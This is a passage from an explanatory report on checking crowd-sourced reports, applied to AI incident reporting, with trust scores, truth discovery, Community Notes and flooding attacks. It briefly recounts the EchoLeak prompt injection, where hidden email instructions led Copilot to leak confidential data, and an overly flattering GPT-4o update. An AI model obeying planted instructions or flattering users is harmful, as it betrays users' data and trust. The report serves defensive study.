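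Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, studied three false rumours from about 10.6 million tweets about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Tweets spreading the rumour outnumbered corrections by 44 to 1 for a story that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the race, 18 to 1 for a conspiracy theory about military contractors, and 5 to 1 for the false identification of a missing student as a bomber. The corrections were few and came late. Neither team chose its rumours at random, so the difference between Chile and Boston may reflect which stories they picked. The Boston figures still show that a claim can be false even when few people deny it.

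AI-generated images and text have since weakened several older checks. Journalists at the BBC used to compare the shadows and weather in a video with the claimed time and date, and listen for the right local accent. A video generator can now produce matching shadows, rain and voices. When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, AI-generated videos of the destruction circulated alongside real ones. Image generators released since early 2025 can also render long passages of readable text, so a one-sentence prompt is enough to fake a screenshot or receipt. Varied wording no longer suggests separate witnesses, because language models can write the same false story in twenty different styles.

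Real evidence has also become easier to deny. Meier describes a video of Syrian protesters being beaten, which the government called fake. Days later, one of the protesters stood in the town square where the beating happened and held up his identity card. The government's denial would sound more plausible today, but the protester's response would still be good evidence because people could go to the square or find someone who knew him. Checks against a known person, place or record have held up better than checks of the file alone.

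### Speed against certainty

This checking takes time. Reports to Uchaguzi in 2013 arrived as events happened, but then had to pass through translation, location and verification teams, so Sambuli and colleagues call the results "near real-time at best". U-Shahid saved time by verifying only certain reports, such as those about immediate threats, violence or grave electoral fraud.

How certain a responder needs to be depends on what they are about to do. As with merging reports, the threshold depends on how bad it would be to act on a false report compared with ignoring a true one. Suppose missing a chance to rescue someone is 49 times as bad as making a wasted trip. The crew should set out if there is more than a 2% chance that someone is there. By this standard, the police in Santiago may have been right to go, at least the first time.

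A report about an AI system can justify one action without justifying another. Withdrawing medical software from every clinic may harm patients who depend on it, so a developer should want strong evidence first. Saving the records of one conversation takes little effort, and it is urgent because companies delete them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers choose to have no data stored at all. If someone takes six weeks to find the right form, the best evidence may be gone before anybody reads the report. On the day a serious report arrives, the people running the reporting system should ask the company to preserve the logs, and then work out whether the report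 is true.

### Five kinds of evidence about an AI system

The table ranks, from weakest to strongest, the evidence that an AI system produced a particular output.

| Evidence | What it adds | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bare account | A claim that someone can follow up | The reporter may misremember, misunderstand or lie |
| Screenshot | The exact words, and often the product and time | Anyone can crop, edit or generate one |
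| Shared transcript, on a page the developer hosts | The service did produce the words, and the user's earlier messages are visible | It may leave out saved instructions, memory or uploaded files |
| Repeat of the behaviour by someone else | The system is capable of it | The original event may still not have happened |
| Logs held by the developer | What the system received and produced on that occasion, and which version was running | The company under suspicion decides what to release |

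A transcript pasted into a report form should be given no more weight than an unsupported account, since anyone can change the text. Reviewers should read even a genuine transcript from the beginning, because the user may have asked the chatbot to play a villain ten messages before the reported one.

The ranking does not cover harm. The developer's logs might show that a chatbot told a patient to stop taking a drug, but only the patient or a doctor knows whether the patient did. The ranking also suits chatbots better than hidden systems. The stroke patient, for example, has only her insurer's letter and her medical history. If staff rejected every report without a transcript, they would lose most complaints like hers. It would be better to treat her account as a reason to ask the insurer for its records.

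Ezell and colleagues set out what an investigator needs when the system is an agent, meaning one that carries out tasks by browsing, buying things or running code. They trace incidents to three kinds of cause. One is the system itself, including its training and standing instructions. Another is the context, such as a badly defined task or a web page with malicious text. The last is an error in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The evidence for these is scattered:

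- The developer or deployer has the activity logs, with the prompts, the pages or emails the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions and the times.
- The developer has the exact version, the settings and a log of recent changes.
- The user may be the only one who knows which accounts and permissions the agent had, or what was installed on the computer.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The public notices describe what happened but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and followed them anyway. Each failure would need a different fix. To find out which occurred, an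 investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. Even the reasoning wouldn't be conclusive, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

### When the fault does not come back

The natural way to check a report about a chatbot is to ask the chatbot the same question. The tester learns much more from a harmful answer than from a good one, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next.

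Suppose a fault appears in 2% of runs. The chance of a clean run is 0.98, and if the runs are independent, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About two times in three, then, a tester who tries 20 times will see nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the tester needs enough runs, n, to make 0.98ⁿ no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

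That means 149 runs. Rarer faults need many more.

| Fault appears in | Chance that 20 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 12% | 29 |
| 2% of runs | 67% | 149 |
| 0.1% of runs | 98% | 2,995 |

A fault in the last row would still produce 1,000 bad answers a day if people asked the question a million times.

A failed attempt to reproduce a harmful answer should lower confidence in the report only a little. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the system gives the harmful answer in 2% of runs, and a 50% chance that it never does. After 20 clean runs, the probability that the fault exists falls from 50% to 40%. After 149, it falls to about 5%, which is a good reason to doubt the report if the tests matched the original conditions.

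A tester who repeats a reported question often doesn't recreate the conditions in which the user asked it. A tester who reaches the model through a programming interface may be missing the standing instructions that the consumer product adds to every conversation. The user may also have had saved preferences, or a long conversation before the bad answer. The model itself may have changed since the report. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. Anyone who waited until mid-May to test a complaint from that week would have been testing a different model. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, because somebody had modified its standing instructions. Once the company reversed the change, outsiders could not reproduce the problem by repeating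 the users' questions.

A tester trying to reproduce an incident should record the version, the access route, the date, the exact prompt and the number of runs. The next investigator can learn much more from "0 of 20 runs, through the programming interface, nine days later" than from "could not reproduce", because the details show how little the test ruled out.

### Labels between true and false

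Ushahidi's early software had two labels, and "unverified" was the default. The Oxford Internet Institute article explains that users could not tell whether an "unverified" report had yet to be checked or had been checked and found inaccurate. After the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, officials working with the map's volunteers wanted to switch the labels off because they could not promise to verify anything, and "unverified" implied that someone was trying to.

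For the 2022 election, Ushahidi added a "false" label and told volunteers to record which methods they had used, according to Ushahidi's *Verification*. But reports that nobody had opened and reports that a volunteer had investigated without success were both still "unverified". An AI reporting system could avoid this with five labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unchecked | Nobody has examined the claim |
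| Unresolved | Somebody has examined it and could not decide |
| Supported | Evidence from outside the reporter's account favours it |
| Confirmed | Logs, an official record or the company's own admission establish it |
| Contradicted | Good evidence counts against it |

Each label should carry a date, the evidence behind it and the name of the person or team who applied it. Ford pointed out that a "verified" tag is useless to people who do not trust the team that applied it. If the evidence is attached, they can judge the report for themselves.

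One report may also need several labels, because it usually contains several claims. In the case of the false drug claim, staff can confirm that the sentence is in the clinic's record. If the appointment was recorded, they can also confirm that the patient never said it. They might label the claim that the transcription software wrote the sentence "supported", and the claim that the patient was harmed as a result "unchecked". A single "verified" label would hide which claims the staff had checked. "Contradicted" covers honest mistakes as well as lies, so a reporter who confused two products would not be accused of lying.

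### Is this fair to the company?

A company named in an unchecked report may lose customers over something that never happened. Careful labels may not protect it, because readers and journalists will repeat the accusation and drop the word "unchecked". Corrections tend to arrive late and reach fewer people, as they did in Boston. A small firm with one product could suffer far more than OpenAI or Google. In some countries, the law treats repeating a defamatory claim much like making it, even if the publisher attributes the claim to someone else.

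These are good reasons not to publish every report the moment it arrives, but they do not justify waiting until a claim is confirmed. The company often holds the only evidence that could confirm the claim, so under that rule it could keep a complaint unpublished by ignoring requests for its logs.

A reasonable compromise is to send the report to the company straight away but keep the company's name out of public view while the claim is unchecked or unresolved. If other evidence then supports the claim, the company should have a fixed period to respond, perhaps two weeks, before the system publishes its name. Staff could shorten the period if people are in immediate danger. The entry should include the company's reply or, if there was none, the date staff asked for the logs. Staff should not label a claim "confirmed" just because the company did not reply.

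If the company later produces logs showing that the event did not happen, staff should change the label to "contradicted" and send the correction to everyone who received the original report.

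## Estimating how far to trust reporters and claims

Checking a single report can take days if it means calling a witness back, asking a company for its logs and repeating a prompt 149 times. A system that receives hundreds of reports a day will leave most of them unchecked, at least at first, so its staff have to decide which ones to check. A *trust score* helps them choose by estimating the probability that a claim from a given reporter, or one particular claim, is true.

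### A reporter's record

The obvious score is the share of a person's past reports that staff have confirmed. But someone with one confirmed report would then score 100% and rank above someone with 98 confirmed reports out of 100. The *beta score* avoids this by adding one imaginary confirmed report and one imaginary refuted report to everybody's record:

score = (confirmed + 1) / (confirmed + refuted + 2)

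| Confirmed | Refuted | Share confirmed | Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.75 |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.79 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.33 |

As a reporter's record grows, the two imaginary reports matter less and the score approaches the plain share of that person's reports that were confirmed. Adding the imaginary reports amounts to assuming that a newcomer is equally likely to have any level of reliability, from always wrong to always right. A system whose staff know that 80% of newcomers' reports are confirmed could instead start everyone with four imaginary confirmed reports and one refuted report, which gives a newcomer a score of 0.8.

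A reporter's reliability score should count only reports that staff have confirmed or refuted. If staff treated "unresolved" reports as refuted, a patient's score would fall whenever a company refused to release its logs. The score is also weak evidence of whether a reporter is right about a new kind of claim. A customer who has correctly reported ten billing errors by a bank's chatbot hasn't shown that they can recognise a wrong drug dose.

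### Working out reliability and truth together

Beta scores depend on somebody checking reports. *Truth discovery* is a family of methods for estimating which sources are reliable and which claims are true when nobody has checked either. Each estimate depends on the other, so these methods usually start with a guess at one, use it to estimate the other, and alternate between them until the estimates stabilize.

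Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied this idea to medical records, where observers may disagree and the patient's true answer is unknown. Their model gives each observer a table of error rates, one for every combination of true answer and recorded answer. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure because it shows which mistakes an observer makes. For example, an observer who always swaps "mild" and "moderate" is never right about either, but the model can estimate that pattern and correct for it.

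*DawidSkene*, Toloka's documentation for a software version of the method, describes the two steps that EM (expectation-maximisation) alternates between. The E-step estimates the probability of each possible true answer from the responses and the current error rates. The M-step then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities. *Deep learning from crowds* describes a later extension that also accounts for how hard each item is, so that people who take on difficult cases don't look careless.

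Wang, Kaplan and colleagues (2012), in *On Truth Discovery in Social Sensing*, adapted the procedure to members of the public who act as sensors, reporting things like potholes or litter. These people report problems and stay silent otherwise, since nobody sends a message about a clean path. The model therefore has three kinds of unknown:

- *a*, the chance that a particular person reports a problem that exists
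- *b*, the chance that the same person reports a problem that does not exist
- *d*, the share of all the possible problems that are real

The E-step calculates the odds that each claim is true:

odds = d/(1 − d) × a/b for each person who reported it × (1 − a)/(1 − b) for each person who did not

For example, three people, Ana, Ben and Chi, can report any of ten roads that a storm may have blocked. The initial guesses are that *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1 for everyone, and that *d* is 0.2. If two of the three have reported a road, the odds that it is blocked are 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 0.67, or 2.67, which is a probability of 0.73.

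| Roads | Reported by | Probability of being blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben | 0.73 |
| 2 and 3 | Ana alone | 0.31 each |
| 4 and 5 | Ben and Chi | 0.73 each |
| 6 to 10 | Nobody | 0.07 each |

In the M-step, the method treats these probabilities as fractions of a blocked road. Before rounding, they add up to 3.14 for all ten roads and to 1.34 for the three that Ana reported. Ana's new values are:

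a = 1.34 / 3.14 = 0.43

b = (3 − 1.34) / (10 − 3.14) = 0.24

The ratio a/b, the weight of one of Ana's reports, falls from 4 to 1.8. For Ben and Chi, whose reports all had support from somebody else, it rises to 5.8. The next E-step uses the new weights, so the claims about roads 2 and 3 become even less believable. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the estimates settled within about ten rounds.

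Nobody has inspected the roads to check the reports. Ana's reports get less weight because neither of the other two reporters agrees with her, and this would happen even if she were the only one of the three who had driven down roads 2 and 3.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in three ways. In the first simulation, between 20 and 110 simulated people made about 100 observations each, covering 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. The method estimated people's reliability more accurately than four earlier methods and accepted fewer false claims. In a simulated park with 1,500 locations, a tenth of which had litter, it found more of the litter than the other methods did, by around 20% once enough people had visited. Counting the reports for each location did worst overall.

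The third test used more than 600,000 tweets from New York City around the time of Hurricane Irene in 2011. The software grouped tweets with similar wording into claims and picked the tweet it rated most credible in each hour. All ten news events the researchers had chosen appeared among those picks. The researchers did not count how many of the other picks were false, which weakens this evidence. Several of the events, such as a presidential visit, were also national news that people on Twitter were probably repeating.

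In the first simulation, every participant was right at least half the time, and in the simulated park, 80% of visitors were right more often than not. If most people reporting a claim are wrong in the same way, the method will rate them as reliable and lower the ratings of anyone who disagrees with them.

### Three witnesses, or one witness three times

The multiplication in the E-step is valid only if people report independently. Suppose we give a claim a 10% chance of being true before hearing from anyone, which is prior odds of 1 to 9. Each report is three times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3.

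Three independent reports: 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, a probability of 75%

Three copies of one report: 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%

Anyone who mistakes copies of one report for separate witnesses can think a claim is probably true when it is probably false. The team behind the Haiti crisis map was somewhat more confident in unverified reports when they clustered in one area, but a widely shared tweet can also produce a cluster.

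In *Using Humans as Sensors*, Wang, Amin and colleagues describe Apollo, a tool they built to discount copied claims on Twitter. Apollo maps who follows or retweets whom. If someone repeats a claim that an account they follow has already made, its formula gives the repeat the same probability whether the claim is true or false, so the repeat doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. If the followed account has not made the claim, Apollo counts the follower as a separate witness.

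The researchers compared Apollo with the 2012 method on tweets from Hurricane Sandy, Hurricane Irene and the Egyptian uprising of 2011, grading each method's 150 top-ranked claims by hand. Apollo's top claims included more confirmed ones, with an advantage of nearly 20% in the Sandy data. Apollo also found all ten of the news events the researchers had picked for Irene, while the 2012 method found seven. The 2012 method had found ten out of ten in its own test.

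Fuel was scarce around New York after Sandy, and volunteer spotters and credit card records showed which petrol stations were selling it. For some claims, this was better evidence than news stories. Thirty of Apollo's top claims gave the status of an identifiable station, and 29 were correct. With so few claims, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 83%, but that is still well above the unfiltered material, less than half of which was true.

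Apollo also ranked opinions and slogans lower, though nobody had planned this. It did so because people tended to pass these on to their followers, whereas several strangers could each see for themselves that a petrol station was open. A similar filter might help AI reporting staff separate a campaign against a chatbot from first-hand accounts of what it did. But a true witness's report adds no weight if that witness happens to follow another witness.

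Judging whether AI incident reports are independent takes some care. Two patients who find errors from the same transcription software are independent witnesses, even though one flaw caused both errors. Two news articles based on one press release count as a single source. People who report only after seeing a news story are harder to classify. Some are repeating the story, but others had the same experience months ago and have just learned that it was worth reporting. Asking "Did this happen to you, or did you hear about it?" on the form would help tell them apart, if they answer honestly.

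### SwiftRiver

Ushahidi tried to build trust scores into its SwiftRiver software, which it developed in response to the overload of messages in Haiti. Volunteers there had got through only half the messages after two weeks, according to BBC News' *Making sense of the web during a crisis*. SwiftRiver collected tweets, texts, emails and news feeds, and users marked items as accurate or inaccurate. Sources with a good record moved up the feed. A companion service called RiverID linked a person's phone, Twitter account and web feeds so that one record could cover them all.

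Each message received a "veracity score" from 0 to 100, based on factors such as the sender's location and other people's votes. A project member told CJR that the team avoided calling anything true because many people can say something false. Jon Gosier, who led the work, told CJR that the aim was to help users "deal with preferred content first, and everything else after", not to automate verification.

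Gosier expected the same software to give different results to users with different preferences. A newsroom might reasonably want that, but a score based on which sources an editor likes can gradually stop reflecting which sources are accurate.

SwiftRiver seems to have failed as a product before anyone learned whether its scores worked. In the notes to an early release, Ushahidi's *SwiftRiver*, the developers asked people not to use it in critical situations without consulting them. By the end of 2011 the team was rebuilding much of the software, and *SwiftRiver Throws a Lifeline to People Drowning in Information* (Hersman, 2011) described a more general tool for filtering and analysing large amounts of information. Ushahidi had also taken on paid client projects to rely less on grants. In an update that MediaShift (2012) published, it admitted that these projects had pulled developers away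 from its own software and that the team had missed many internal deadlines.

By March 2013 a second rebuild of SwiftRiver was under way. Blow (2013), in *Google Reader is dead / long live Swift River*, suggested offering it to people who needed a new news feed reader, but worried that it already looked too little like a humanitarian tool. Another member of the mailing list replied that nothing on the SwiftRiver site had ever worked for them. Emmanuel Kala of Ushahidi apologised and explained that the old interface was hard to navigate and the old design made it hard to add features. None of these accounts includes a test of whether high-scoring sources were more accurate than low-scoring ones.

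### Community Notes

Far more evidence exists for Community Notes, a feature of the social network X on which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. At first, a note appeared publicly if a large majority of its raters found it helpful, which favoured whichever political side had more raters. In March 2022 the company switched to an algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called *bridging*. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) credits the change with making ratings less polarised.

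Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the formula. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The first two terms are the average rating on the whole site and the user's own generosity. The product at the end represents viewpoint. It is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The software infers these leanings from patterns in past ratings, so nobody has to label users as left-wing or right-wing. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's score, which measures the helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint can explain. The basic rule is to publish a note if its score is at least 0.4 and its leaning is less than 0.5 in either direction.

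In a simplified example, 90 raters have a leaning of +1, ten have a leaning of −1, and everyone has a baseline rating of 0.3.

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Average from all 100 | Score (iₙ) | Leaning (fₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 |

A simple average would rank Note A first, but bridging publishes only Note B because Note A's support comes from people expected to like it.

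Wojcik and colleagues found in survey experiments that notes chosen this way improved people's understanding of misleading posts more than notes chosen by a supermajority vote. People who saw the notes on Twitter were also less likely to share the posts. The researchers all worked for Twitter, but others have since reached similar results. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites studies in which notes cut resharing by 45% to 62%, and one in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

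The price is that most notes never appear. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most people who will see the post have already seen it. The algorithm in effect starts every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero, a harsher version of the beta score's two imaginary reports. A note whose real ratings would earn it 0.6 in the long run therefore needs 18 of them to reach 0.4:

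0.6 × 18 / (18 + 9) = 0.4

Many notes never get that far. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed all the main algorithm's other tests, and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no more ratings from eligible raters after the first day. Hostile raters can also keep a note hidden. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates "good" and "bad" raters, and Laprevotte cites a finding that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, can suppress the helpful notes they target.

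### Reporters who appear only once

Most people whom an AI system harms will probably report it once. The patient with the false drug claim has no record, and neither does anyone else in the queue, so they all get a beta score of 0.5 and can't be ranked. Truth discovery doesn't solve this either. Wang and colleagues found their method accurate when people made several observations on average and some of them overlapped. If a thousand strangers each describe a different private conversation, the software has nothing to compare and will return its starting assumptions. The formula also treats silence as evidence, which makes sense for drivers on the same road but not for people who couldn't see the conversation.

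Some people report AI problems regularly, including security researchers, hospital safety officers and consumer advisers. Reliability scores might work for them, preferably with a separate score for each subject. *Quality of Information in Mobile Crowdsensing* (2017), a survey of truth discovery, mentions later versions of the method that allow for expertise that varies by subject.

Dawid and Skene's model is even better suited to the people who review reports, because it needs many overlapping labels. If three reviewers label every report, each soon builds up hundreds of labels that can be compared with other people's. The model could then show, for example, that one reviewer tends to file self-harm cases under "bad advice". Bridging could also help. If a developer's engineer and a consumer advocate usually disagree, a report that both find credible probably deserves attention. Their agreement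 should raise a report's priority, but disagreement shouldn't lower it, because some true reports will never convince both.

For one-time reporters, it makes more sense to score the claim than the person. Staff can apply the beta formula to each type of evidence, so that a newcomer's report is scored on the record of everyone who has sent similar evidence. If staff have confirmed 33 reports that came with a transcript on the developer's own site and refuted seven, the next such report starts at 34/42, or 0.81. If they have confirmed 12 bare accounts and refuted eight, the next bare account starts at 13/22, or 0.59.

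Laprevotte proposes a related rule for Community Notes. The rule publishes a note if the ratings behind it are at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as those behind several notes that X has published. It rejects a note whose ratings are no stronger on any measure than those of a note that X has marked as unhelpful. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published about three quarters of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 more. A sample of raters judged these extra notes about as helpful as the notes that X had published but the rule had not. Nobody has tried the idea on incident reports, but staff could move a report up the queue when its evidence is at least as good in every respect as that of several reports they have confirmed.

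### Are trust scores fair?

Scores based on people's records can easily shut out newcomers. If staff always start with the highest scores and never reach the bottom of the list, a newcomer with a score of 0.5 will stay there, because nobody checks the reports that would raise it. Newcomers may also give up. Laprevotte notes that Community Notes authors whose first note was published were far more likely to write another.

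Minorities face a different problem, because the scores reflect the checkers' mistakes. If two groups of reporters are both right 80% of the time, but staff read one group's language poorly and wrongly refute a quarter of its true reports, that group's scores will settle near 0.6 and the other's near 0.8. Methods based on agreement have a similar bias. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice only in Kreyòl, relatively few people can corroborate the report.

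A dishonest person can also build up a good record and then use it to get a false report believed. Somebody who files 18 accurate reports about trivial faults will have a score of 0.95. If the next report is a damaging lie and staff refute it, the score falls only to 0.90. Wang, Amin and colleagues left this problem for future work. Giving old reports less weight helps a little, but it also erases the record of an honest person who reports once a year. It is safer to check every serious accusation, however high the reporter's score.

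Finally, a reporter's track record has to be attached to an identity. RiverID linked phones and accounts, and Birdwatch's first contributors had to verify a phone number. A nurse reporting software that her own hospital bought may not be willing to do that. The system could instead give her a random code to reuse, without asking for her name. But anyone can discard a code and ask for a new one. A person with one confirmed and three refuted reports could do this to raise their score from 0.33 to the starting score of 0.5. Lowering the starting score would discourage this but would also rank every honest newcomer lower. One person could also hold a hundred codes at once.

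Scoring claims instead of people avoids much of this bias, since it doesn't require names or penalize newcomers. But people who interact with a hidden system rarely have a transcript, so their reports will still tend to start with lower scores.

Scores should decide only the order in which staff check reports, never which reports they reject. But when the backlog is permanent, reports at the bottom of the list are effectively rejected, because staff never reach them. Staff should therefore spend part of their time, perhaps a tenth, checking reports drawn at random from the whole list. If 30 of 200 randomly chosen low-scoring reports turn out to be true, then about 15% of all low-scoring reports are probably true. Among 4,000 low-scoring reports, that would be about 600 true ones, give or take 200.

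The people doing these checks should not see the scores, which could influence their judgement. Some of the sampled reports should also go to a second reviewer who knows the reporter's language or the setting. If that reviewer keeps confirming reports that the first reviewer refuted, the staff need to correct their own decisions before using them to calculate more scores.

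## Floods of false and worthless reports

Random checks can find true reports at the bottom of the list as long as they make up enough of it. Someone who holds a hundred reporter codes, or runs a script that creates thousands, can change that within a day. *Flooding* means submitting so many false or worthless reports that the system misleads its users or staff cannot find the real ones. Reports meant to mislead people have to look plausible, but reports meant to bury real complaints can be rubbish, because they only have to use up the staff's time.

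### Who would flood a reporting channel?

| Kind of flood | Usual motive | What arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fabrication | Money or politics | Invented reports under invented or borrowed names | Comments to a US regulator, 2017 |
| Sybil attack | Control of a count or a vote | One party posing as many independent reporters | Simulated cars on Waze |
| Sabotage by a few people | Rivalry or fun | Decoys, or damage to other people's work | Two DARPA contests |
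| Protest submissions | Anger at a company or at the channel | Off-topic reports from many real people | Review bombing |
| Machine-written reports | A reward for each valid report | Plausible accounts of flaws that do not exist | curl's bug bounty, 2025 |
| Honest surge | None, since the fault is real | Many true reports at once | Complaints about GPT-4o, 2025 |

The kinds overlap, since a fabrication campaign often uses Sybil accounts. The last row covers honest surges because they can look just like attacks to the people who receive the reports.

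Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose systems that pool individual complaints about one AI product to find its faults. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use, so the best evidence about floods comes from other channels. Several kinds of people might still flood an AI channel. A rival could make a competitor's medical software look dangerous just before a hospital chooses a supplier. Campaigners might ask their supporters to report a chatbot, and some supporters would describe things they had only read about. A company with a real fault to hide would gain from thousands of silly reports about its product, because they would make the true ones less believable. Anyone who wants to discredit the channel could plant a false report, wait for staff to publish it, and then reveal the hoax.

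*Review bombing* is the best-known form of protest submission. People post large numbers of bad reviews within a few days to punish a company, often for something other than the product they are reviewing. In 2019 Valve, which runs the computer games shop Steam, decided to leave off-topic review bombs visible but to exclude all reviews from the affected period, including honest ones, when calculating a game's score. An AI reporting system could likewise keep protest reports on file but leave them out of its totals. Somebody would still have to decide what is off topic. An artist who uses a medical-harm form to complain that a developer trained on their drawings has a genuine grievance and should be directed to a different channel.

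### Pranksters and a saboteur

In 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the balloon-hunting contest that later inspired Patrick Meier's Verily project. Most submissions to the winning MIT team were false, according to *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013). Some included faked photographs of people disguised as DARPA officials. The team inspected the pictures by hand and compared each sender's internet address with their claimed location, according to *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020).

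The senders had little stake in the contest. A team member told Campus Technology, in *MIT Takes Prize for Balloon-Based Experiment in Social Networking* (2009), that some of them "had fun spamming us with false information". According to the same article, the researchers planned to check how closely the reported coordinates matched. People who have seen a balloon will give slightly different coordinates, because none of them knows exactly where it is. Identical coordinates suggest that everyone copied them from one source, such as a planted post.

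Genuine witnesses to an AI failure should disagree a little about details such as the time or the exact words. Checking for these differences is less reliable now that a language model can add them to fake reports on request.

Two years later, DARPA offered $50,000 to the first team that could piece together five shredded documents. A team at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) put the scraps on a virtual board and let anybody move them. The team entered two weeks late, solved the first three puzzles and climbed to second place. Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues (2014), in *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving*, analysed the records of the 3,500 participants. The crowd was good at repairing honest mistakes. On the third puzzle, people rejoined about 62% of wrongly separated pieces within 84 seconds.

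Then members of a competing team began pulling the pieces apart. In Nautilus' *how crowdsourcing turned on me*, one of the platform's creators recalls watching thousands of hours of work disappear in seconds. The attacks went on for three days, and the team never completed another puzzle. In an anonymous email, the attackers claimed to have recruited a crowd through an online message board, but Stefanovitch and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of a large crowd. *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge* attributes the sabotage to one software engineer working over a couple of nights.

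The attacks lastingly damaged the volunteers' confidence, even though the board was easy to restore from a backup. Activity on the site fell roughly tenfold afterward. *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving* reports that one attack took up 72 minutes, of which only 19 were active sabotage and the rest were spent on recovery.

The UCSD team let strangers undo one another's work. A reporting system can avoid this by letting the public add reports and comments but allowing only accountable staff to merge records, change labels or close cases. That would stop this kind of sabotage, though a saboteur could still send decoys. It would also protect reporters' morale, which is harder to restore than data.

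### A thousand cars that did not exist

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many users. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), a different team from the one that developed the truth-discovery method, tested such an attack on Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic speeds from its users' phones. They used software that imitated phones, ran their tests on empty roads in the small hours, and stopped whenever a real user came near.

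One simulated car moving slowly was enough to show a traffic jam if no real users were around. Where real drivers were present, the attacker needed to outnumber them. From their tests, the researchers inferred that Waze did not take a simple average of the speeds, but gave extra weight to the larger group:

estimated speed = (majority's speed × size of majority + average speed × size of minority) / total cars

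Suppose two real cars pass at 65 mph and three fake ones at 30 mph. The simple average is 44 mph, which is above the 40 mph at which Waze marked congestion on a highway. The weighted rule gives:

(30 × 3 + 44 × 2) / 5 = 35.6 mph

The map would therefore show a jam. Favouring the majority sensibly prevents one stopped car from appearing as a jam, but it also gives an advantage to whoever can create the most accounts. A single script registered 1,000 accounts in a day. Waze had begun to require a text message to confirm each new account, but older versions of its software let the researchers skip this step.

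Fake accidents and roadworks also spread from Waze to Google Maps within about two minutes, without any further check, though fake jams did not. Organisations that share AI incident reports with one another could spread a fabricated one just as quickly, and each new copy might look like confirmation.

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on simulated cars never meeting real ones. When two users seem to be close together, the server sends one phone a random code to broadcast over its short-range Wi-Fi. The other phone proves it is nearby by sending the code back to the server. In road tests at about 65 mph, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart.

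Over months, these meetings build a network of links between accounts. The server starts from a few trusted places, such as the Wi-Fi in a known café, and follows links at random for a few steps. These walks often reach real drivers, because they have met one another, but rarely reach the fakes, which are linked to the rest of the network only through the attacker's own phones. The server gives low scores to accounts that the walks seldom reach.

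The researchers tested the scoring only in simulation, with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. If the attacker had a single real phone, a randomly chosen fake account scored lower than a randomly chosen real one more than 98% of the time. The attacker had to drive around with about 500 real phones to make the scores no better than guessing, so an attack is possible but expensive. Smaller groups of fakes were harder to detect, and the figure was 90% for a group of 20.

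Even a perfect ranking would hurt some honest users. In one test, the researchers classed the lowest-scoring 10% of accounts as fake, but at least 100 of those 1,100 accounts must have belonged to real drivers. A company would also have to record which users had been near each other.

This defence can't transfer directly, because two people who use the same chatbot have no reason to meet. The idea of starting from a few trusted points is still useful, though. A hospital, a trade union or an advice centre could give single-use codes to people it has dealt with in person. A code would show that somebody trustworthy had met the reporter, without revealing the reporter's name. To send many false reports, an attacker would need to fool these organisations repeatedly instead of filling in a web form.

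### Borrowed names and blocked websites

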